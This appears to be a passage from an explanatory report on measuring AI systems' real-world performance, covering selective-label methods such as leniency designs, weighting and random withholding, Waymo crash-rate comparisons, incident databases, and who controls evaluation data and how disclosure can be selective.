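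To see how a model would do at the strict judge's release rate, researchers start with the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. They rank them by the model's risk score and count the riskiest 100 as jailed. Suppose 40 of those 100 missed their court dates, as did 50 of the remaining 800. Releasing only those 800 leads to 50 missed dates per 1,000 cases, compared with 70 under the strict judge. The researchers can make this comparison without guessing what anyone a judge had jailed would have done.

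This works only if the two judges have comparable defendants, which random assignment provides. The lenient judge must also have handled enough cases for the result to be precise. The method can't test a model that would release more than 90% of defendants, because outcomes are known only for the 90% the lenient judge released. It also tests the model together with the lenient judge, whose 100 jailed defendants stay in jail even though a model working alone might have released some of them.

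The same table can be used to estimate how often people the strict judge jailed would have missed court dates. The lenient judge released 100 more defendants and had 20 more missed court dates, which suggests that 20% of the extra people missed theirs. Economists call this a leniency design. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic and uses the assignment of decision-makers to analyze more formally what the data can establish.

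*Leniency Designs* (2025) sets out two conditions. Assignment must be random, and it must affect outcomes only through the decision. The second condition would fail if, for instance, the lenient judge also sent people reminders of their court dates.

The 20% estimate assumes that the lenient judge released everyone the strict judge would have released, plus another 100. Suppose instead that the lenient judge jailed 30 people whom the strict judge would have released, and 15 of them would have missed their date. The lenient judge must then have released 130 people whom the strict judge would have jailed, and 35 of those missed their date, which is a rate of about 27%.

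Judges who differ in skill will often disagree in this way. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) discusses an argument by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu that the standard version of the assumption requires all judges to be equally skilled. In an example from *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, judges decide whether people were negligent. The most accurate judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable, while the least accurate finds 55% and 45% liable. The accurate judge is stricter overall but much more lenient towards careful people, so ranking judges by overall strictness gives the wrong order for that group.

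Some defendants would be jailed by every judge, so comparing lenient and strict judges can't show how these defendants would have behaved if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling in the missing outcomes where experts consistently agree, assuming that the experts are right. That is reasonable if they agree because of their expertise, but if they agree because of a shared prejudice, the method will add that prejudice to the data as fact.

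A more recent paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), studies judges who already see an algorithm's recommendation. It develops methods for selectively observed outcomes and finds that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This makes it less likely that judges' unrecorded knowledge generally outweighs the algorithm's advantage, at least in that court system.

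### Bounds on what nobody observed

If one AI makes all of a bank's lending decisions, the bank has no lenient judge to learn from, but it can still calculate the lowest and highest possible default rates across all applicants. In the earlier example, the bank approved 80% of applicants and 5% of those defaulted, which is 40 out of every 1,000 applicants. The overall default rate would be 4% if none of the 200 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 24% (240 out of 1,000) if all of them would have.

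The range is always as wide as the share of cases with no outcome, here 20 percentage points. A larger sample with the same approval rate doesn't narrow it, but an assumption about the refused applicants can. If they are between one and four times as risky as approved ones, the overall rate is between 5% and 8%. Readers who doubt the assumption can still use the wider range.

Comparing judges who differ in leniency can also narrow the range. Based on the strict judge's records, between 7% and 27% of all defendants would miss their court date. Based on the lenient judge's records, the share is between 9% and 19%. Both judges received the same mix of people, so the narrower range applies to both, apart from chance differences.

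### Weighting the cases that were observed

Bounds may be too wide to be useful. *Inverse-probability weighting* produces a single estimate. It works like the reweighting of chatbot conversations, except that the weights come from each case's chance of being observed rather than from known totals. A case with a 20% chance of being observed counts as five, because it represents itself and four others. Take two groups of loan applicants:

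| Group | Cases | Observed | Observed failures | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 720 (90%) | 36 (5%) | 1.11 | 40 |
| B | 200 | 40 (20%) | 12 (30%) | 5 | 60 |
| Both | 1,000 | 760 | 48 (6.3%) | | 100 (10%) |

The raw failure rate is 6.3% because the records contain few people from the riskier group. Weighting restores the true proportions and gives 10%.

This assumes that within each group, whether a case is observed is unrelated to whether it fails. That is doubtful if a loan officer met the applicants in group B and approved the most convincing 20%. If 40% of the other 160 would have defaulted, the true overall rate would be 11.6%, and the bank's records would not reveal the error. The estimate also depends heavily on a few cases, as it did with the chatbot conversations. Two more defaults among the 40 people observed in group B would raise the estimated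 overall rate by one percentage point.

### Approving or withholding at random

A bank can make the assumption true by approving some refused applicants at random. If it approves 20 of the 200 and 6 default, it can estimate that about 60 of the 200 would have defaulted. Adding the 40 known defaults gives an overall default rate of 10%. The refused applicants' unrecorded qualities don't bias the estimate because chance decided which of them got loans.

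For alarms and alerts, the equivalent is to withhold some at random, as Penda Health did when it ran its AI adviser silently for half of its clinical officers. Corbin and colleagues proposed withholding 5% of the alerts that tell doctors to skip a blood test. The doctor then orders the test as usual, and its result counts 20 times in the analysis. In their simulations, this recovered the models' true performance. The method also handles doctors who override an alert for reasons they don't record, because the analysis uses only results from the randomly withheld alerts. Withholding fewer alerts makes the estimate less precise, since each result then has a larger weight.

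Withholding those alerts leads to some unnecessary blood tests, but withholding the hospital's alarms could lead to deaths. If the hospital withholds 50 of its 1,000 alarms, about 15 of those patients will deteriorate, and staff could have saved seven or eight of them. The hospital would learn that the alarm is right about 30% of the time, give or take 13 points. To halve that margin of error, it would have to withhold 200 alarms, including those for about 30 patients who could have been saved.

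Randomly withholding alarms is very hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alarm works. It is easier to defend before anyone knows whether it works, which is also when randomised trials are usually justified. A hospital could limit the harm by withholding only borderline alarms, but it would then learn little about the clearest ones. With bail, the people at risk include potential victims of crime, who have no say in whether a court releases someone at random.

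*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* treats the choice as a trade-off between losses incurred while learning and better decisions later. In a version that IBM Research (2021) presented, a successful approval earns 1 − *c*, a failed one loses *c*, and a refusal earns nothing. A decision-maker who cares only about the current case should approve anyone whose chance of success is above *c*. One who also wants to learn should accept somewhat worse odds at first, because the outcomes will improve later decisions. When applicants can't be told apart, the best policy becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. The calculation accounts for the ethics of these approvals only if *c* includes harm to borrowers and others as well as the lender's losses.

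### When the population changes as well

A hospital considering a model from elsewhere has two problems at once. The first hospital has outcomes only for patients its doctors chose to test, and its patients may differ from the new hospital's. Suppose the two groups in the weighting example were patients at the first hospital, and the new hospital has equal numbers from each group:

| Correction | Estimated failure rate at the new hospital |
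|---|---|
| None | 6.3% |
| For the different patients only | 9.5% |
| For the missing outcomes only | 10% |
| For both | 17.5% |

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed a method for making both corrections when estimating a model's error. It needs outcomes from the first hospital but only the characteristics of patients at the new one, so the new hospital can use it before adopting the model. The estimate has two parts:

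**Estimated error = average predicted error for the new hospital's patients + weighted average of (actual error − predicted error) for tested patients at the first hospital**

A second model supplies the predicted errors. The weights are larger for the kinds of patients who are common at the new hospital and for those whom doctors at the first hospital rarely test. Combining the weights with the predicted errors makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in either, because the remaining bias depends on the product of the mistakes, which is much smaller than either one when both are small.

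Ulichney and Coston tested the method on a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. The main experiment used real patient characteristics, but the researchers generated the outcomes, so they knew the model's true error. Older patients had higher risks, and the researchers made their outcomes increasingly likely to be missing.

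The new method had the least bias at all three hospitals, but it wasn't always clearly more accurate when random error was also counted. Correcting only for differences between the patients did about as well at one hospital, and correcting only for missing outcomes did about as well at another. At the third, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

The researchers then used real results from four laboratory tests, including markers of heart strain and muscle damage. These results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For heart strain, the new method estimated much larger errors at two of the hospitals than a method that corrected only for missing outcomes. The choice of correction could therefore affect whether a hospital adopts a model, but the researchers couldn't tell which estimate was right, because nobody knows what the untested patients' results would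 have been.

The method requires that patients with the same recorded characteristics face the same risks at both hospitals. Every kind of patient must have some chance of being tested, and the new hospital can't have kinds of patient that the first one lacks. Like ordinary weighting, the method also assumes that among patients who look alike in the records, doctors' decisions to test are unrelated to the outcome. But doctors often order a test because someone looks ill in a way the records don't capture. When Ulichney and Coston added such an unrecorded factor to simulated data, their method still performed fairly well when the factor's influence was small, but every method they tried became more biased as that influence grew.

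## What can counts of accidents and incidents show?

A hospital has no results for the patients its doctors didn't test. Driverless cars leave a fuller record, because American companies must report their crashes and one of them, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive. Researchers mainly use three kinds of record:

| Record | What it counts | Who reports | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
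| California disengagement reports | Times a test car's automation stopped driving, and test miles | Companies with testing permits | Whose cars are safer |
| Federal crash reports | Crashes with the automation on shortly beforehand | Manufacturers and operators | How often the cars crash per mile |
| Crash-rate studies | Crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers | Researchers, often the company's own | Safety in other places or at other companies |

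### Disengagements and crash reports

A disengagement happens when a test car's automation stops driving and a person takes over. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Dividing each company's disengagements by its miles isn't a reliable way to rank them, because a person may take over when the car is about to hit something or when they feel uneasy. A company that tells its drivers to take over early will look worse than one that tells them to wait. Testing on difficult streets will also make a company look worse. The companies' disengagement reports also omit simulations and any driving under a deployment permit. Lin and colleagues point out that the DMV doesn't present the reports as comparisons between companies.

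California updated its rules on April 28, 2026, according to a California State Assembly hearing paper (2026). The new measures include system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, and companies must report their mileage (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). These events probably reflect safety better than disengagements do, although hard braking is sometimes the right response.

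Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies, under its Standing General Order, to report crashes in which a vehicle's automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. At first companies had to report any physical contact, but in June 2025 NHTSA set damage thresholds closer to those for reporting a crash to the police. If the number of reports fell after that date, the cars wouldn't necessarily have become safer.

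Reports also outnumber crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) began with 3,773 filings and ended with 2,668 incidents on public roads. Companies file updates, and two companies sometimes report the same crash, as General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise did. For driverless operation, Waymo enters the operator as "none", while Cruise entered "remote". A researcher who selects only "none" for 2021–2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

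A tow can be a misleading sign of a serious crash, because companies often collect an automated car that can't continue driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. If researchers count any crash with a tow as serious, reversing accidents appear to make up ten times as large a share of automated cars' crashes as of human drivers'. If they count only crashes in which the other vehicle was towed, no reversing accidents qualify as serious.

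### Waymo's crash rate, step by step

The federal reports don't include mileage, so no one can calculate a crash rate from them alone. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared crash rates in a 2024 study of 7.14 million miles driven without a human driver. According to Jang, they found 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Their peer-reviewed follow-up in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than among human drivers, 92% fewer involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

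The newest figures, on Waymo's Safety Impact page, use the same methods and cover 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026. To count injury crashes, Waymo starts with those it reported to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which the car was in a parking space, because the car wouldn't be counted in police data. That leaves about 183 crashes, or 0.67 per million miles.

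The human benchmark comes from police reports and official mileage estimates for the same counties, and excludes freeways. It has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's record counts crashes the second way, so comparing it with the first figure would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is. For the United States in 2022, the two methods give 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

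Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive within each city. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive equally in both, so their citywide average is 4. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2. A fleet with 4 crashes per million miles would match the citywide average but have 23% fewer crashes than human drivers on the same mix of streets. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

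The last adjustment is for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA's researchers estimate that this is true of 32% of injury crashes. If the police record only 68 of every 100, dividing the benchmark by 0.68 corrects for the missing ones and raises it by 47%. The results are:

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
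| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance, 841 more than Waymo.

Waymo calculates its margins of error using the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events. A count of 183 is compatible with a long-run average between about 157 and 212, so the reduction would be between 79% and 85%. But that range accounts only for chance. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the same data give a reduction of 74%, which is outside the range. Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily calculate a margin of error for the correction, and that under-reporting may vary from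 place to place.

The reduction in crashes with serious injuries was larger, at 95%, but that estimate is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

### An outside analysis

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021–2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for unreported crashes, the researchers read the companies' descriptions and removed incidents that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police, instead of adding missing crashes to the human total. Waymo had 64 remaining crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 per million (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

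The choice of which crashes to include can reverse the result. The study's figures allow three versions of the comparison:

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would or might have reported | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would clearly have reported | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

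The top row is unfair to Waymo because it compares all of its crashes, however minor, with crashes serious enough for a police report. The other two rows depend on the companies' own descriptions and on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were reportable. Teoh and colleagues checked those judgements against whether the federal records mentioned police involvement. The records did so for 16% of the crashes judged not reportable, 42% of the uncertain ones and 68% of the reportable ones, so the judgements were at least consistent.

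Jang's results suggest that the descriptions leave out a lot, though. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to the descriptions alone. The model judged 240 of 512 crashes not reportable even though another field in the record named a police agency. In 237 of those 240, the description never mentioned the police.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

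The two studies' human benchmarks for injury crashes help to explain why San Francisco looks so different. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, its benchmark would be 1.33 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.69 in Los Angeles, very close to the 1.33 and 1.73 that Teoh and colleagues use. In San Francisco, however, Waymo's figure would be about 4.6, while theirs is 1.27. They used the whole urban area, including Oakland, but Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself during their study. Waymo's benchmark is probably a better match for its driving, but the estimate of 841 avoided crashes depends heavily on it, since San Francisco accounts for about 500 of them.

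The IIHS analysis uses an independent method but relies on Waymo's own mileage. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's president says the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but that the current data system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

### Empty cars, bad drivers and easy roads

About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. The figure was 44% when the driverless car had someone in it, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down by 82%. This is a strong reply, especially because the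 airbag comparison doesn't rely on a correction for unreported crashes.

Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it is measuring the change from how people actually drive, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a car that is safer than the average driver isn't necessarily as safe as a careful driver.

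Insurance data can also account for the better safety equipment in newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for the latest models, so the age of the human-driven vehicles explains little of the difference.

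Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's five cities also get little snow. The company combines all its software versions to get enough data, so a bad update could go unnoticed in the average. If a new version doubled the injury crash rate over 10 million miles, it would add about 7 crashes to the 183, raising the overall rate by only 4%.

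The results are also weak evidence about other companies. Chen and Shladover (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human benchmark, but Cruise had significantly more. Cruise had driven only about 750,000 driverless miles, but the difference is still a reason not to treat Waymo's record as evidence about driverless cars in general.

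### Comparing types of crash when nobody knows the mileage

Jang compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Crashes during left turns across oncoming traffic, and similar crashes, made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. This doesn't show that driverless cars have fewer of these crashes, because the shares would also fall if they had more crashes of other kinds.

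Rear-end crashes allow a more informative comparison because each has a striking vehicle and a struck one. If how often a car is struck depends mostly on how much it is driven, that count can stand in for its mileage. Researchers call this *quasi-induced exposure*. Human drivers strike as often as they are struck, a ratio of 1. Driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, a ratio of 0.12.

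This evidence covers every company that reports, and the ratio was still only 0.14 without the dominant operator, although that figure is much less precise. However, a car that brakes abruptly may get hit from behind more often, which would lower the ratio even if the car were no better at avoiding the one in front. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another car at a 91% lower rate than human drivers, which suggests that the low ratio isn't only due to other drivers hitting them.

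### Why deaths take so long to count

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a spotless record may prove little. Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is *p*. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n***

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule works for any rare event. If a chatbot does no harm in 1,000 test conversations, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful conversations per million.

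Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They used a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the figure given in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). If a car drove that far without a death, this would show with 95% confidence that it was no more deadly than the average human driver.

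Each death increases the distance needed to show the same thing:

| Deaths so far | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |

Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. To measure a death rate to within 20%, researchers need about 96 deaths, because the margin of error on a count of 96 is about 19. Cars that were 20% safer than human drivers would reach that count after about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that demonstrating reliability could take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and that test driving alone can't demonstrate it before release.

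Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, but it considers that too few to publish a separate comparison for deaths. It includes deaths in "serious injury or worse".

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles of Waymo driving. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million. A fleet with the human rate would have had a 33% chance of no fatal crashes over that distance, so the result is weak evidence that Waymo prevents deaths. This human rate is twice the one RAND used, partly because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets rather than deaths on all roads. At this rate, a fleet would need only 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it matches the human fatal crash rate.

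The calculation also assumes that the car and its use stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini notes in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo keeps updating its software and expanding to new cities, so miles from 2022 are weaker evidence about the cars on the road now.

### Incident databases and medical-device reports

For chatbots and most other AI systems, researchers often have to rely on public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which draws largely on news reports. Journalists choose stories that are unusual or shocking. Suppose an AI system causes 1,000 minor harms and 10 dramatic ones, and the press covers 1% of the minor harms and 80% of the dramatic ones. The database would contain 10 minor harms and 8 dramatic ones, so dramatic harms would make up 44% of its entries but only 1% of all the harms the system caused.

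The total number of reported incidents is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much the systems are used. The total can rise just because journalists have become more interested, and several articles about one event can become several entries unless an editor combines them.

The US Food and Drug Administration's public database of medical-device reports depends less on the press, because manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have contributed to. But someone has to suspect the device before a report is made. If an AI tool and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later without anyone connecting the delay to the software. A device that gives false alarms may generate more reports than one that misses cancers, because the alarms annoy its users every day.

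To measure under-reporting, researchers need a source that doesn't depend on the reports. In NHTSA's estimate for road crashes, Blincoe and colleagues (2023) combined police records with insurance data and a national telephone survey, which could pick up crashes the police never heard about. People fail to report a much larger share of crashes with only property damage than of those with injuries, so police records make the typical crash look worse than it is. Researchers could similarly ask a random sample of chatbot users about harm and check how many cases had reached a database.

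When there is no survey, two separate lists can give a rough estimate of the total number of incidents. Suppose one database has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 20 are in both. The second database contains a fifth of the incidents in the first. If it also contains a fifth of all incidents, there are 400 in total, and 240 are on neither list. This method, called *capture–recapture*, assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Databases that use the same news stories break this assumption. They overlap more than independent lists would, so the estimated total will be too low.

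Incident reports are better at revealing kinds of harm that nobody thought to measure. In 2023 a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged her. A crash-rate study would count this as one more injury crash, but the details revealed a separate danger in how the car behaved after the collision. The case contributed to the end of Cruise's driverless programme. Incident reports also depend heavily on the reporter. Cruise failed to report this crash fully, and NHTSA later reached a consent order with the company over that failure.

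### Testing a claim with an "evaluation contract"

Lin and colleagues propose an *evaluation contract*, a statement of the assumptions that must hold before anyone uses monitoring records to compare systems. An evaluator starts with the claim, identifies the evidence it would need and checks for four kinds of mismatch.

A suitable claim to test is Waymo's statement of September 24, 2026 that the data are "unequivocal" and that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries they would otherwise have suffered.

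| Possible mismatch | What the contract requires | Waymo's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The measure matches the thing claimed | Waymo counted injury crashes and assumed at least one injured person in each |
| Exposure | A suitable denominator | 271.3 million miles, matched by area but not by time of day |
| Domain | A stated range of conditions | City streets in five areas with little snow |
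| Capture | An account of who recorded the events and how | Waymo reports its own crashes, while the human figures come from police records and an estimate of what they miss |

Lin and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose who controls the data and who chose the comparison. Waymo controls the data and chose the comparison here, but it publishes its methods and lets anyone download the data.

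Assuming one injured person per crash is cautious, since some crashes injure several people. The larger problem is "at least", because 841 is a central estimate rather than a minimum. It also assumes that human drivers would have covered the same miles, although some passengers might have taken a bus or stayed at home. Even if they would have driven, the number depends heavily on the benchmark:

| Human benchmark | Expected injury crashes | Fewer with Waymo | Reduction |
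|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's | 1,024 | 841 | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 696 | 513 | 74% |
| With IIHS's wider area for San Francisco | 625 | 442 | 71% |
| With both changes | 425 | 242 | 57% |

The bottom row is deliberately harsh on Waymo, because people do leave some injury crashes unreported and Waymo's cars don't drive evenly across the whole Bay Area. Even in that row, Waymo has less than half the injury crashes expected of human drivers. The data therefore support the claim that its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets in these five areas, but they don't show that at least 841 people were spared.

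The contract helped identify the assumptions, but finding out which ones mattered took separate calculations. Lin and colleagues describe it as conceptual and say others still need to turn it into working procedures. The contract also can't make up for missing data. Zoox, another robotaxi company, doesn't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so nobody outside the company could test a similar claim about its cars.

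## Who controls the data, and what can outsiders see?

Outsiders can recalculate Waymo's crash rate because Waymo publishes its mileage. For most other AI systems, whoever owns the records decides who sees them. The developer, the cloud host, the application company and the organisation using the system (a hospital, for example) may each hold different records, as with the bank's AI-assisted loans, so tracing an output to its outcome can require permission from several owners. A regulator sees what companies must report and anything else it has the power to demand. Rao and colleagues list the lack of shared information about data, model components and incidents as one of the problems that affect every kind of monitoring.

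### How owners limit access

Contracts set many of the limits on what outsiders can see. METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about the results. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR signed off on the final text, according to METR (2026). Readers can't tell from the published text whether either company changed a finding.

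Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. To judge a model's risks, evaluators may need information that a company regards as a trade secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this leads to arguments and redactions.

Researchers without a contract must follow the same terms of use as everyone else. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which reviewed the policies of seven AI companies, points out that companies can restrict a researcher's account and that many block certain requests. Someone studying whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice may need to ask for it, and the company may be unable to tell this from misuse.

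Companies may also release only aggregate figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. An outsider would need the records of individual tasks to recalculate these rates.

Privacy law limits what hospitals can share, even when they want to. EU law allows organisations to use identifiable health records only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent or research with safeguards. An American hospital generally needs the patient's authorisation unless it meets the conditions of an exception.

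### What owners are protecting

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Removing names doesn't make these conversations anonymous, since neighbors may still recognize a small-town teacher who writes about having a rare disease. Business customers have secrets too, such as unreleased software, and may have chosen a supplier because it promised not to share them.

Some records are also dangerous to publish. A log of successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards, for example, would help other people do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this kind of misuse and commercial sensitivity as two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work.

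Outsiders who have seen withheld material sometimes agree with the owner's decision to withhold it. Anthropic made five redactions in connection with a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR (2026) judged that publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about one of them.

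Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them and make the test worthless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that access arrangements have to protect both developers and evaluators.

A study done with the data's owner can also be better than an independent one. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that independent evaluators can do some work without a company's help but sometimes need access to its systems. Hicke and Tomlinson needed Microsoft's logs to show how unusual WildChat's users were. Only the operator can randomise which users get a new model. An independent researcher with a badly biased sample may therefore be further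 from the truth than a company employee with complete records, though readers have to trust the employee.

### How selective disclosure distorts the evidence

A company can mislead people without publishing anything false. Suppose it runs 100 studies of its product's effects and is more willing to publish the favourable ones:

| Finding | Studies | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 70 | 63 | 7 |
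| Unfavourable | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| All | 100 | 75 | 25 |

Of the published studies, 84% are favourable, compared with 70% of all the studies. This is selection bias again, except that the missing cases are whole studies. Readers can calculate limits on the overall favourable share only if the company says how many studies it withheld. If it says 25, they can calculate that between 63% and 88% of all the studies were favourable.

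The company can also choose which outcome to report. Suppose an AI tool has no effect, and the company measures 20 unrelated outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. The chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, and the company can publish that one. The company can do the same by choosing which months or groups of users to report.

The denominator of a success rate is even harder to check. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running its models. If these were the only two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 30% of tasks to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 57% even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI groups tasks by length and gives some results by type, which makes such a shift easier to spot. Outsiders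 still can't check which tasks it counted, or whether staff had stopped giving agents work that the agents usually failed at.

Companies are also hard to compare because some disclose more than others. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI does much worse on real research tasks than forecasts based on METR's tests suggest. The argument uses data from OpenAI and Google but little or none from Anthropic, which Naam says hasn't released comparably detailed data. These data therefore can't show whether the conclusion also holds for Anthropic. Publishing detailed results also gives a company's critics more evidence to use against it, which is a reason for other companies to publish less.

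Medical researchers reduce this kind of bias by registering a trial before they know its results. An AI company could similarly announce in advance which users, period and outcomes it will report, but it could still decide not to run a study that might embarrass it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) criticized the policy proposals of the time for leaving companies free to choose which evaluations to conduct.

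### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 to learn how people use Claude without having its staff read their conversations. It works roughly as follows:

1. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short description of features such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
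3. Claude reads a sample of descriptions from each group and writes a title and summary for it, such as "help with planning staff rotas", again without private details.
4. The system drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the summaries of the rest for anything that could identify someone.
5. Claude arranges the remaining groups under broader headings. Analysts can browse these and see, for example, which topics are more common in one language than another.

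Clio lets a company study far more conversations than it could safely publish, without asking for volunteers. But it protects privacy by removing rare kinds of conversation, and serious harms are often rare. If Clio dropped every group with fewer than 500 users, bad medical advice that reached 200 people might never appear as its own group and could be counted only within a broad category such as "health questions". Lowering the threshold would reveal more such cases but make the people in them easier to identify.

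Clio summarises conversations, but most outcomes happen later and elsewhere. It can show that people asked about chest pain but not whether they went to hospital. Anthropic runs Clio, so outsiders see only the findings that Anthropic looks for and decides to publish.

### Research rooms, donated chats and legal protection

National statistics offices protect people's records by using a *secure research room*, where approved researchers can analyse individual records but cannot take them away. The room may be a remote connection. Staff check each table before it leaves and remove figures that cover too few people. This arrangement would suit outcome research well, because researchers can join two sets of records inside the room and choose their own comparison, but it is slow and expensive. If an AI company ran such a room, it would still decide which records went in, unless the law or an independent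 body did.

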